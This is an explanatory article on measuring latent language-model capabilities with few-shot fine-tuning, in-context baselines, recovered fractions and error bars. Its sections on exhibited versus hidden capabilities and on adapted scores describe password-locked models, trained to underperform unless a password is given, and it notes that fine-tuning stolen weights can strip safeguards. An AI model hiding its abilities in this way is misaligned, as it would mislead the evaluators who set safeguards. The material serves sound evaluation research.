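# Measuring what a language model can do by adapting it to a few examples: few-shot fine-tuning and meta-learning

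## What is being measured

Few-shot fine-tuning means training an already trained language model a little further on a small number of worked examples, from one to a few hundred. Companies mostly do this to make a model better at some job. Evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, also use it to measure what a model can do. They test the model, train it briefly on examples of the task, and test it again on different items. If the second score is much higher than the first, the model may have had an ability that the first test missed. Meta-learning is a related technique in which a developer trains a model across many tasks so that it adapts to a new one after very little training. It can prepare a model for the same measurement.

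The usual alternative is direct evaluation, which means testing a model with a prompt (the text a user types in) and without changing the model itself. A latent capability is an ability that the model has but does not show under direct evaluation, and elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out such an ability. Elicitation matters most in safety testing. If a test underestimates how much a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer may release the model without the stronger safeguards it needs. An overestimate is less worrying, but it can lead the developer to hold back a harmless model.

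### How a score and an ability come apart

The most mundane cause is how answers are marked. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and asked each model to end with the line "Final answer: [answer]", which a short program then searched for. On open-ended mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, got the format wrong more than 60% of the time. Its score was 30.4 points lower than when a second language model judged whether the answers were right, and 29.0 of those points came from answers the program could not find. The judge model agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample, so it is reasonably reliable. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 5.4 points on the same problems.

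A model can also lose points when it follows the format. Google's Gemma-3 27B almost always wrote the requested line when it answered questions about a passage, but it still lost 28.7 points, largely because its answers were too wordy for a measure based on overlapping words. A looser rule for extracting answers doesn't reliably help. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a single set of outputs marked under three extraction rules, which gave 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct answers. The loosest rule gave the lowest count and sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

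An unclear instruction can also make a model fail an item it is able to do. If a prompt says "describe the bug" and the marker expects corrected code, a model that could have written the correction scores zero. For reasons like these, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and looks for a pattern across similar items before diagnosing a weakness.

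Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long described this gap as one between competence and performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to language models. In their example, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries does badly in a dim room, though he still has the skill. They argue that safety training often has a similar effect, making a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task but leaving its chance of success when it does try roughly unchanged.

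Scores can also be too high. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so a good score on them is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to check any procedure that raises a score for both kinds of error.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give working definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which they describe as informal because they knew of no rigorous account.

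A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if at least one reasonable prompt leads it to do this. The capability is *hidden* from a party, such as an outside auditor, if such a prompt exists but the party does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from the auditor while a hobbyist who happened to find the right prompt uses it every day.

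The definition depends mostly on the word "reasonable". Greenblatt and colleagues rule out any prompt that itself effectively provides the capability. Their example is translating single words from French to English. The prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not contain a French-English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could then pass by looking words up. Without this restriction, nearly any model that can copy from its prompt would count as having nearly any ability that can be written out on a page.

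Some cases are harder than the dictionary. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can add, and a prompt that exhaustively explains and demonstrates how to multiply using additions. The model then multiplies, doing the additions itself but taking the method from the prompt. Whether that prompt counts as reasonable is a judgement call.

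The definitions also make it very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Even after a thousand prompts fail, the next one might work. This is a large part of the appeal of fine-tuning, which might bring out the ability without anyone having to find the right wording.

### What training changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute, from an input text, a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Prompting the model does not change its weights, even during in-context learning, where the user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model's answers improve as a result.

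Training does change the weights. The trainer supplies an input together with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in it. A gradient step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

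$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. A model's original training takes a huge number of these steps over a large part of the written internet. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and takes more steps on new examples. Fine-tuning on five examples may take a few dozen steps, because the trainer usually goes over the same examples many times.

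Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each chosen matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. Training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, meaning B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two together hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Training fewer numbers saves memory, and the evaluator can remove the adapter to recover the original model.

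The measurement needs two separate sets of examples. The model trains on a small support set, and the evaluator then tests it on a query set. Testing the model on an item that is in both sets measures memory. Greenblatt and colleagues, for instance, set aside 30% of the problems in each of their datasets for training meant to bring out abilities, and a different 20% for checking the result.

### Revealed or learned

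An evaluator can read a prompt and see whether it contains a dictionary. With fine-tuning, the evaluator can read the support set, but the change it made to the model is spread over thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them how much French the training added.

Sometimes the content of a task shows whether a model already had a skill or could have learned it from the examples. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on five French words with their translations, and it then translates two thousand other words correctly. Five examples do not contain two thousand translations, so that vocabulary must already have been in the weights. But if the task is a cipher that shifts every letter by three places, five examples contain the entire rule, and a model that had not been trained on the cipher before could learn it from them. The interpretation therefore depends on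 how much of the skill the examples contain, and nobody knows this for most tasks of interest, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning an experiment.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revealed* capabilities, which are inherent in the model, from *learned* capabilities, which it shows only because someone has carefully optimised the procedure for eliciting them. They point out that language models learn quickly, so an evaluator can credit a model with an ability it acquired during the test. They list telling the two kinds apart as an open question and suggest that information theory might help. Excess description length, which measures in bits how much a model absorbed from its training examples, is an attempt to use information theory this way.

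Harding and Sharadin reach the same difficulty by asking what "the model" refers to. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, and the adapted score strictly belongs to that one. They think fine-tuning differs from training proper only in degree, so no natural line separates revealing an ability from teaching it. But if the model can be made to succeed with very little computation compared with the original training, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. This seems right within limits, but a model can also learn a simple new rule, such as the cipher, with little computation.

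*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) can elicit it, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. On a strict reading, this makes it unclear whether a model that shows an ability only after training on three examples acquired the ability or already had it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the definition of a capability from the method of detecting it. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt could elicit it, and they treat fine-tuning as a way to detect the capability when no one has found such a prompt.

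### Who will use the model

The importance of distinguishing an existing skill from a newly trained one depends on who will use the model. Many people can only send it prompts, through a website or a programming interface. They can't use an ability that appears only after new training, so a score that includes it is too high for them. Others can train the model because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or because they have stolen a copy. If they can add the missing skill with fifty examples and an afternoon's computing, it makes little practical difference whether the model already had it. Greenblatt and colleagues state that their definition of possessing a capability covers misuse through prompts and leaves out what users with access to fine-tuning could easily elicit.

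*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should estimate the score a model would reach with about as much extra work, including fine-tuning, as a motivated bad actor would put in. It argues that someone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so testing only the safeguarded model would not give an upper bound on the risk. It also acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear point at which an evaluator should stop.

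A user who can only prompt the model can still paste in a dictionary, which complicates the prompt-only case.

The definition of possession excludes prompts that supply the skill, so that the model is described fairly, but a person who wants to misuse the model may still use them. A safety evaluator may therefore want to include such prompts if the user in question could plausibly write them.

Evaluators should report how they obtained a score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without this information is really a claim about a testing configuration.

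### The adapted score and the recovered fraction

The measurement involves three scores. The direct score is the model's score before adaptation. The adapted score is its score on the query set after training on the support set. The reference score is an independent measure of the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues obtained a reference score by training models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then testing them with the password.

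The recovered fraction relates the three:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{adapted score} - \text{direct score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{direct score}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 35% under direct evaluation and 59% after training on a few examples, and the reference score is 65%. Direct evaluation understates the model's ability by 30 points, and training recovers 24 of them, so the recovered fraction is 24/30, or 0.80.

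An adapted score is accurate if it matches the reference score to within chance variation, understated if it is lower, and overstated if it is higher. The invented model's 59% is understated by 6 points, but with a query set of only 200 items the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so part of the shortfall could be chance. A recovered fraction of 0 means the training closed none of the gap, and 1 means it closed all of it.

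Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one, uses a similar formula. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023), who called it the performance gap recovered. There the starting point is the weaker model's score and the ceiling is the score of a strong model trained on correct labels. Results from that field show two ways the number can mislead. In one run in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6% and the trained model reached 21.2%, a recovered gap of 119.51%. The ceiling was only another model's score, and a better training method beat it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the starting score exceeds the ceiling, as it did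 on one test, by 0.894 to 0.891. When the gap is that narrow, a tiny change in either score can greatly change the fraction or flip its sign.

The fraction also doesn't depend on where the points came from. If 14 of the invented model's 24 points came from abilities it already had and the other 10 from what it learned from the examples, the result would still be 0.80.

Real models usually have no reference score, because no one has hidden a known ability in them that a password would unlock. The evaluator has only the 35% and the 59%. Those scores are equally consistent with a true ability of 60% and with a true ability of 90% and a poorly chosen support set. They are also consistent with a model that could score at most 40% when it was released and learned the rest from the examples.

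## Setting up the measurement: prompted baseline, examples and test items

The gain from a direct score to an adapted score depends partly on how hard the evaluator tried to get a good direct score. If a single confusing prompt gets 35% and fine-tuning then reaches 59%, much of the 24-point gain may be due to the poor prompt. The choice of examples and test items can shift the 59% just as easily. Evaluators should write down all these choices before training starts, because it is hard to choose fairly after seeing the scores.

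### The prompted baseline

The simplest baseline is a zero-shot prompt, which contains an instruction and no worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. For instance, someone asked for a table of 200-metre world records can't tell which columns to include.

Worked examples usually settle questions like this, so the evaluator also needs an in-context learning score, measured with the same examples in the prompt that fine-tuning will later use. Suppose the model scores 35% zero-shot, 50% with sixteen examples in the prompt, and 59% after fine-tuning on those sixteen. Fifteen of the 24 points gained then needed no change to the weights. If the reference score is 65%, the recovered fraction is 24/30, or 0.80, from the zero-shot score but only 9/15, or 0.60, from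 the in-context score. Both starting points are direct scores, so evaluators need to say which one they used. The in-context score is the better choice for measuring what fine-tuning adds.

Examples help much more on some tests than on others. GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with as many as fitted in the prompt. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, the three scores were 78.9%, 78.1% and 79.3%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of WebQuestions was unfamiliar to GPT-3 and that the examples let it adapt to that style. This seems plausible because the examples can't have supplied the answers to the test questions.

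The format of the examples also affects the score. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be one word. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot in the ordinary format, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example and 86.4% with many. The same format lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20%, so a prompt that suits one model can understate another's ability. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, and current models may gain less from examples that only show the format.

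Brown and colleagues describe in-context learning as a form of meta-learning in which the original training is the outer loop. During this training, the model develops a broad set of skills and an ability to recognise patterns. In the inner loop, it uses those abilities to adapt to the task in the examples as it processes a prompt. In optimisation-based meta-learning, the inner loop is instead a few gradient steps. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training, so an in-context gain is as ambiguous as a fine-tuning gain.

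They drew new examples at random for every test item, but a fine-tuned model has trained on a single support set. To make the prompted model a fair baseline for fine-tuning, the evaluator should put that same support set in the prompt for every item. The order of the examples also affects the answers. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) averages over all 120 orders of five examples. Sixteen examples have far too many orders for that, but an evaluator can average over several random ones.

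### What the test format demands

A model may have an ability and still do poorly on a test of it because of the test's form. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for features that make a test harder but are unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, presenting sums as word problems adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

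Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models without fine-tuning, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability in two ways. For reasoning problems, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model might give $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3 for the coat, but still write something else when asked for the answer. For grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

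The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar (only narrowly for grammar, at p = 0.046), but not for problems like the chair and coat. The Pythia models mostly didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding method.

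Fine-tuning on a few examples can raise a small model's score a lot by teaching it to cope with the test's format, even if its knowledge of the subject hasn't changed. The gain is a real case of elicitation, but a better-designed direct test might have found the same ability without training. Evaluators can check by running a multiple-choice version alongside the written one. They need to allow for guessing, which gives 50% when there are two options, and to choose the wrong options carefully. Hu and Frank mention another study in which models did worse at choosing than at writing, and they suspect this was because its wrong options were deliberately difficult. Hu and Frank did not test in-context learning or any model above 70 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how much the format affects scores in today's largest models.

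### How much the wording matters

A model can also give different answers to two prompts that ask for the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks without changing their meaning and gave every version to 13 models. They discarded a rewording if either of two automatic checks found a change in meaning. Human annotators agreed with this pipeline on 92 to 98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the differences came from the wording, not random sampling.

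Faghih and colleagues compare the usual score on the original wording with three others. The average score is the share of correct answers across all wordings. The strict score counts a question only if the model gets every wording right, and the any-wording score counts it if the model gets at least one right. These are the results on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that often invite a popular misconception:

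| Model | Original | Average | Strict | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

The original and average scores are close because many changes in individual answers cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across the wordings of each question. But the result changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted on 23% of the questions.

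Faghih and colleagues treat the any-wording score as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, since a model is very unlikely to give a correct free-form answer by chance. This is convincing when a question has thousands of possible answers, but less so when it has two plausible ones, the truth and the popular myth. A model that guessed between them independently on eight wordings would be right at least once more than 99% of the time. The any-wording score also uses the best wording for each question, chosen after the marking, whereas a model has a capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense only if a single prompt works across the whole task. So 85.7% is not a reference score for GPT-4.1, although it suggests that fine-tuning could raise the 76.3% without teaching the model any facts.

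A score can also rise because a model declines to answer less often. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to reword each question before answering, using part of SimpleQA, a factual benchmark. Six of the seven got more answers right. But while GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Fine-tuning on examples that always contain an answer could plausibly have the same effect. Evaluators should therefore report wrong answers and refusals separately, and use the same set of wordings before and after training.

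### Choosing the examples

Support sets have no standard size. Perez and colleagues used 5 examples for prompts and 32 for fine-tuning. More examples usually raise the score, but they also give the model more information about the skill, which makes it harder to argue that the model already had it. Testing a few sizes, chosen in advance, shows how quickly the score rises with the number of examples.

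The simplest way to choose the examples is to draw them at random from the same pool as the test items. For classification tasks, Perez and colleagues also made sure every category appeared at least once. An evaluator trying to bring out a dangerous ability may prefer to have an expert write the best examples possible. That is reasonable, but the result from one carefully made set doesn't show how well a typical set would work.

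Keeping the support and query sets apart takes more than checking that no item appears in both. If one item is a reworded or translated copy of another, both need to go on the same side of the split. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows how overlap can inflate scores. Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model, on exact, reworded or altered copies of benchmark items, then compared its accuracy on the copied items with its accuracy on the rest of the same benchmark. With exact copies from MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, the model scored 15 points higher on the copied items because it had seen those particular problems.

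In most other cases the gap was at most 3 points, because accuracy rose almost as much on the uncopied items as on the copied ones. Separating the two sets properly would not remove this gain. For two of the three benchmarks (one of logic puzzles, the other of reasoning problems in story form), scores did not significantly improve on a different test from a similar area. The exception was again MBPP, where training on altered copies also helped on a second programming test. The researchers call the usual pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improved at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. Another possible explanation is that the training removed an obstacle found only in that benchmark, such as an odd answer format. Either way, to support a claim about a skill, an evaluator should test the adapted model on a second benchmark that does not share a source with the support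 set.

The model's original training data may also have included the test items. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test items from GPT-3's training data, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

### Settings chosen with extra data

Researchers have to choose the prompt, the number of training steps and other fine-tuning settings. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set, an additional group of labelled examples. In 2021 Perez and colleagues pointed out that many published "few-shot" results had relied on large validation sets. They called this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labelled data, so researchers have to use them to choose the settings too.

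They tested choosing a prompt by cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. They also tried a method that predicts each example from those before it. On 41 kinds of factual question, with five examples each and nine models, the prompts chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best available prompt and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help.

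Fine-tuning had the same problem. Perez and colleagues took ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, and used only 32 examples to choose among 16 combinations of two settings. Averaged across eight language tasks, the best combination scored 77.2%, the worst scored 69.4%, and the mean of all 16 was 73.9%. Choosing by cross-validation gave 73.0%, slightly worse than choosing at random. ADAPET had previously looked better than two older methods, which scored 74.1% and 76.8%, but that lead disappeared when its settings were chosen without the validation set.

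Perez and colleagues recommend including every validation example in the count of labelled examples, reporting all the settings tried, and ideally running the final test only once. By this count, a result that used 16 training examples and 500 validation examples needed 516 labelled examples. An evaluator can avoid needing validation examples from the task being tested by choosing the settings on other tasks and keeping them fixed, as long as the evaluator reports that those tasks supplied the extra data.

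A validation set less clearly spoils a measurement of latent capability. Choosing one of 16 settings passes at most four bits from the validation set to the model, which is far too little to teach most skills. A bad actor with 500 labelled examples would probably tune the settings too. The evaluator can't claim that 16 examples were enough to bring out the ability, but the model may still have had the ability before training.

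Choosing settings on the query set is a mistake because it favours settings that scored well by chance. If 16 settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score will be about 4.4 points too high on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, since the scores of settings tested on the same items tend to vary together. Picking out the most impressive of many comparisons causes a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation scores, reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

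### How uncertain the score is

Suppose an evaluator draws five support sets of 16 examples, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and tests all five copies on the same 400 items. The scores are 52, 58, 61, 55 and 64%, with a mean of 58%. The standard deviation s measures how far the draws spread around that mean, and the standard error (SE) measures how uncertain the mean is:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{(-6)^2+0^2+3^2+(-3)^2+6^2}{5-1}}\approx 4.7,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 2.1$$

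To get a 95% interval from five draws, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by 2.78, a value from Student's t distribution. The result is 58%, plus or minus 5.9 points. The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give plus or minus 4.2 points, which is too narrow because five scores give only a rough estimate of the true spread. With a single draw, the evaluator could have reported 52% or 64%.

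The 400 items are also a sample, from all the questions the evaluator could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for items marked right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of items:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{400}}\approx 0.025$$

The standard error from the choice of the 400 test items is about 2.5 points. If those items happen to be easy, they are easy for all five copies, so the spread between the draws doesn't reveal the problem and more draws don't fix it. Treating this error and the error from the draws as independent gives a combined standard error of about 3.3 points, a slight overestimate because some randomness in the answers enters both. With twenty draws and the same spread, the combined error would fall only to about 2.7 points. Using 1,600 items would halve the error from the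 choice of items.

This problem is widespread in few-shot image recognition, where researchers usually build hundreds of small tasks from one dataset and reuse the same images many times. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) recalculated the intervals with no image used twice. One dataset had 840 test images of textures, enough for at most eight separate tasks of 100 images each. On it, one method's result changed from 79.59 ± 0.52% to 84.00 ± 4.50%. The narrow interval only describes how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same 840 images.

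Related items cause a similar error. Fifty questions in eight wordings each make 400 prompts, but if the model always gets all eight wordings of a question right or all eight wrong, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the standard error is 7.0 points instead of 2.5. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related items as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

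Many models' answers are also partly random. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Evaluators sometimes make the model always give its most probable answer instead. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model that way. The model would then always be right on a true-or-false question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it got right 40% of the time. This can shift the score, and it makes the differences between questions larger.

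Comparisons can be much more precise than single scores. If the evaluator tests the same items before and after training and takes the difference on each one, the effect of item difficulty partly cancels. For a direct score of 35% and an adapted score of 58% on 400 items, the standard error of the gain is about 3.4 percentage points if the evaluator ignores the pairing. It is about 2.4 if the evaluator uses the pairing and the before and after results have a correlation of 0.5.

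The same method works for support sets. Suppose in-context learning with the five sets above gives 49, 54, 58, 50 and 60%. The mean is 54.2%, and its interval overlaps heavily with the one for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is ahead on every set, by 3, 4, 3, 5 and 4 points, so its average advantage is 3.8 points, plus or minus 1.0. That interval covers only the choice of examples, so the evaluator still has to add the error from the items. Pairing can reverse a conclusion. On a set of traffic-sign images, Lafargue and colleagues found that the method that looked significantly worse in the usual analysis was significantly better when they compared the two methods task by task.

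The uncertainty also affects the recovered fraction. With a direct score of 35%, a reference score of 65% and an adapted score of 58%, the fraction is 23/30, or about 0.77. The choice of examples alone could make it anything from 0.57 to 0.96, even if the other two scores are exactly right.

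## Fine-tuning on a handful of examples

To fine-tune a model on a few examples, an evaluator has to decide how to format them, which part of the text to train on, which weights to change and when to stop. A bad choice in any of these can make the fine-tuned model's score too low, even if the model has the ability being measured.

### The procedure

The evaluator first turns each example into a prompt followed by the answer the model should give. For a film review, the prompt might be "Review: a dull, overlong film. Sentiment:" and the answer "negative". The prompts should use the same format as those in the direct test.

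It also helps to have the model answer in words. An older method for classification tasks adds a new output layer that picks a category, but that layer starts with random weights and has to be trained on only the few examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, using 16 examples of RTE, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Answering "Yes" or "No" in words worked better overall.

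The evaluator then computes the loss on the answer. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For N examples, each with a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.16.

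The formula leaves out the prompt tokens. If it counted every token equally, most of the training on a 200-token question with a three-token answer would go into predicting the question. Counting every token makes sense when the examples have no separate question and answer. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) count every token in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* because their examples are strings from an invented language.

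Next, the evaluator chooses whether to train all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Mosbach and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar results on RTE with 16 examples, although LoRA has done badly in other work.

The evaluator also has to set the learning rate, the size of each gradient step, and the number of passes over the examples. Mosbach and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and 40 passes, raising the rate gradually over the first tenth of the steps. With 16 examples in batches of eight, 40 passes take 80 gradient steps. Meta-learning aims to find starting weights that need far fewer steps.

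The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of passes through the training examples, chosen in advance on other tasks. The alternative is to test saved copies of the model on a validation set during training and keep the best one. In one of Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, 50 held-back items were enough to identify the copies that scored well on unfamiliar test items. Scores on those 50 items correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full test. But an evaluator with only 16 examples can't hold back 50 for validation.

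Finally, the adapted model answers the query set in the same prompt format as in training, with no examples in the prompt. The sampling settings and marking rules should match those of the direct test.

### Many passes over few examples

A single pass over 16 examples usually changes the weights too little to matter, so fine-tuning often needs many passes, despite the apparent risk of memorising the examples. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 passes and recorded which pass gave the best result. The median best pass was 7.5 for Llama-2 models, 12 for OPT models and 37 for Llama-3 models. They note that some earlier studies that found fine-tuning worse than prompting had trained for only one to five passes.

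In a simplified picture of why repetition works, each example's gradient has two parts. One is shared by all the examples, such as the change that makes the model answer with a single word, and the other is specific to that example, such as the change that makes "negative" more likely after one particular review. Averaging over 16 examples leaves the shared part at full size, while the specific parts partly cancel and shrink to about a quarter of their size if they are unrelated. Early steps therefore mostly teach the task. Once the model has learned what the examples have in common, further steps mostly make it memorise individual answers.

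Training for too long leads to overfitting, where the model fits the support set (the few examples it trains on) in ways that don't carry over to new examples. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the support set while it rises on other examples. Another sign is that results vary widely between runs with different support sets.

A score below the level of guessing is a more striking sign. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and scored four possible names, so guessing would get 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always favoured names that had come after descriptions in training. The same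 thing could easily happen with a much smaller training set, such as 16 examples, if one answer appears too often.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other skills. Ghosh and colleagues mention that fine-tuned models lose some of their general language abilities. An evaluator can check for this by running an unrelated benchmark before and after training. If a model gets better at chemistry questions and worse at French, the chemistry score is still usable. The damage matters more if the task depends on the lost skill, for example if the model gets worse at arithmetic that the chemistry questions require. Lampinen and colleagues guarded against such losses in one experiment by mixing question-and-answer examples into a training set made mostly of short articles.

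Fine-tuning can also lower the scores of models that write out long working before they answer. If the support set contains only bare answers, every gradient step makes the model more likely to skip the working. The adapted score on multi-step problems can then fall below the direct score, even though the model would still solve them if it worked through them. Much shorter responses after training suggest that this has happened.

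An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that it matters whether the working comes before or after the answer. They trained Gemini on examples of an invented algebraic operation. With eight examples, adding a sentence that identified the kind of expression improved the results when it came before each answer, but not when it came after. Sentences written by a language model didn't help either, though the researchers hadn't tuned the prompt for generating them.

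### Fine-tuning compared with in-context learning

Early studies suggested that in-context learning handled unfamiliar test items better than fine-tuning did. But most of them prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as a model with 350 million. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods on the same seven OPT models from Meta, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used 16 examples for each method and repeated the comparison with ten random sets of examples.

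They tested the models on ordinary items and on HANS, a set of trick items in which two sentences share most of their words but one doesn't necessarily follow from the other. The methods did about equally well on ordinary items. When the training examples came from RTE, fine-tuning scored 12 points higher on HANS at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points higher at 13 billion, but 2 points lower at 30 billion.

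Those figures come from the saved copies that did best on ordinary items. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion parameters, but that conclusion seems to depend on choosing the copies by their scores on the trick items, which were also the test items. On a paraphrase-recognition task, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. The other 60 might still be able to recognise paraphrases, since fine-tuning on 16 examples may be a poor way to bring out that ability.

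Lampinen and colleagues reached a different result in 2025. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as training data or in its prompt. The material used invented words so that the model couldn't already know the answers. One training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on these reversals, and much better on simple syllogisms. With the celebrity sentences in its prompt, the model got nearly every item right. On a smaller version of Gemini, however, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some tests.

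Most of these training sets were large, but the experiments on the invented algebraic operation included sets of only a few examples. The operation turns 35 to the power x into x to the power 35 and sin(x) into meep(x), and it has a separate rule for products. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning with small numbers of examples, such as four or eight. Its results barely changed as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. Lampinen and colleagues describe this work as exploratory. They fine-tuned on only three sets of each size, and they measured overlap with the correct expression rather than exact match.

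They also narrowed the gap on the factual tests by prompting a model with the training material, having it write rephrasings and inferences, and adding that text to the fine-tuning data. In many cases this did better than in-context learning. It requires no extra examples from people, so an evaluator with a very small support set could try it.

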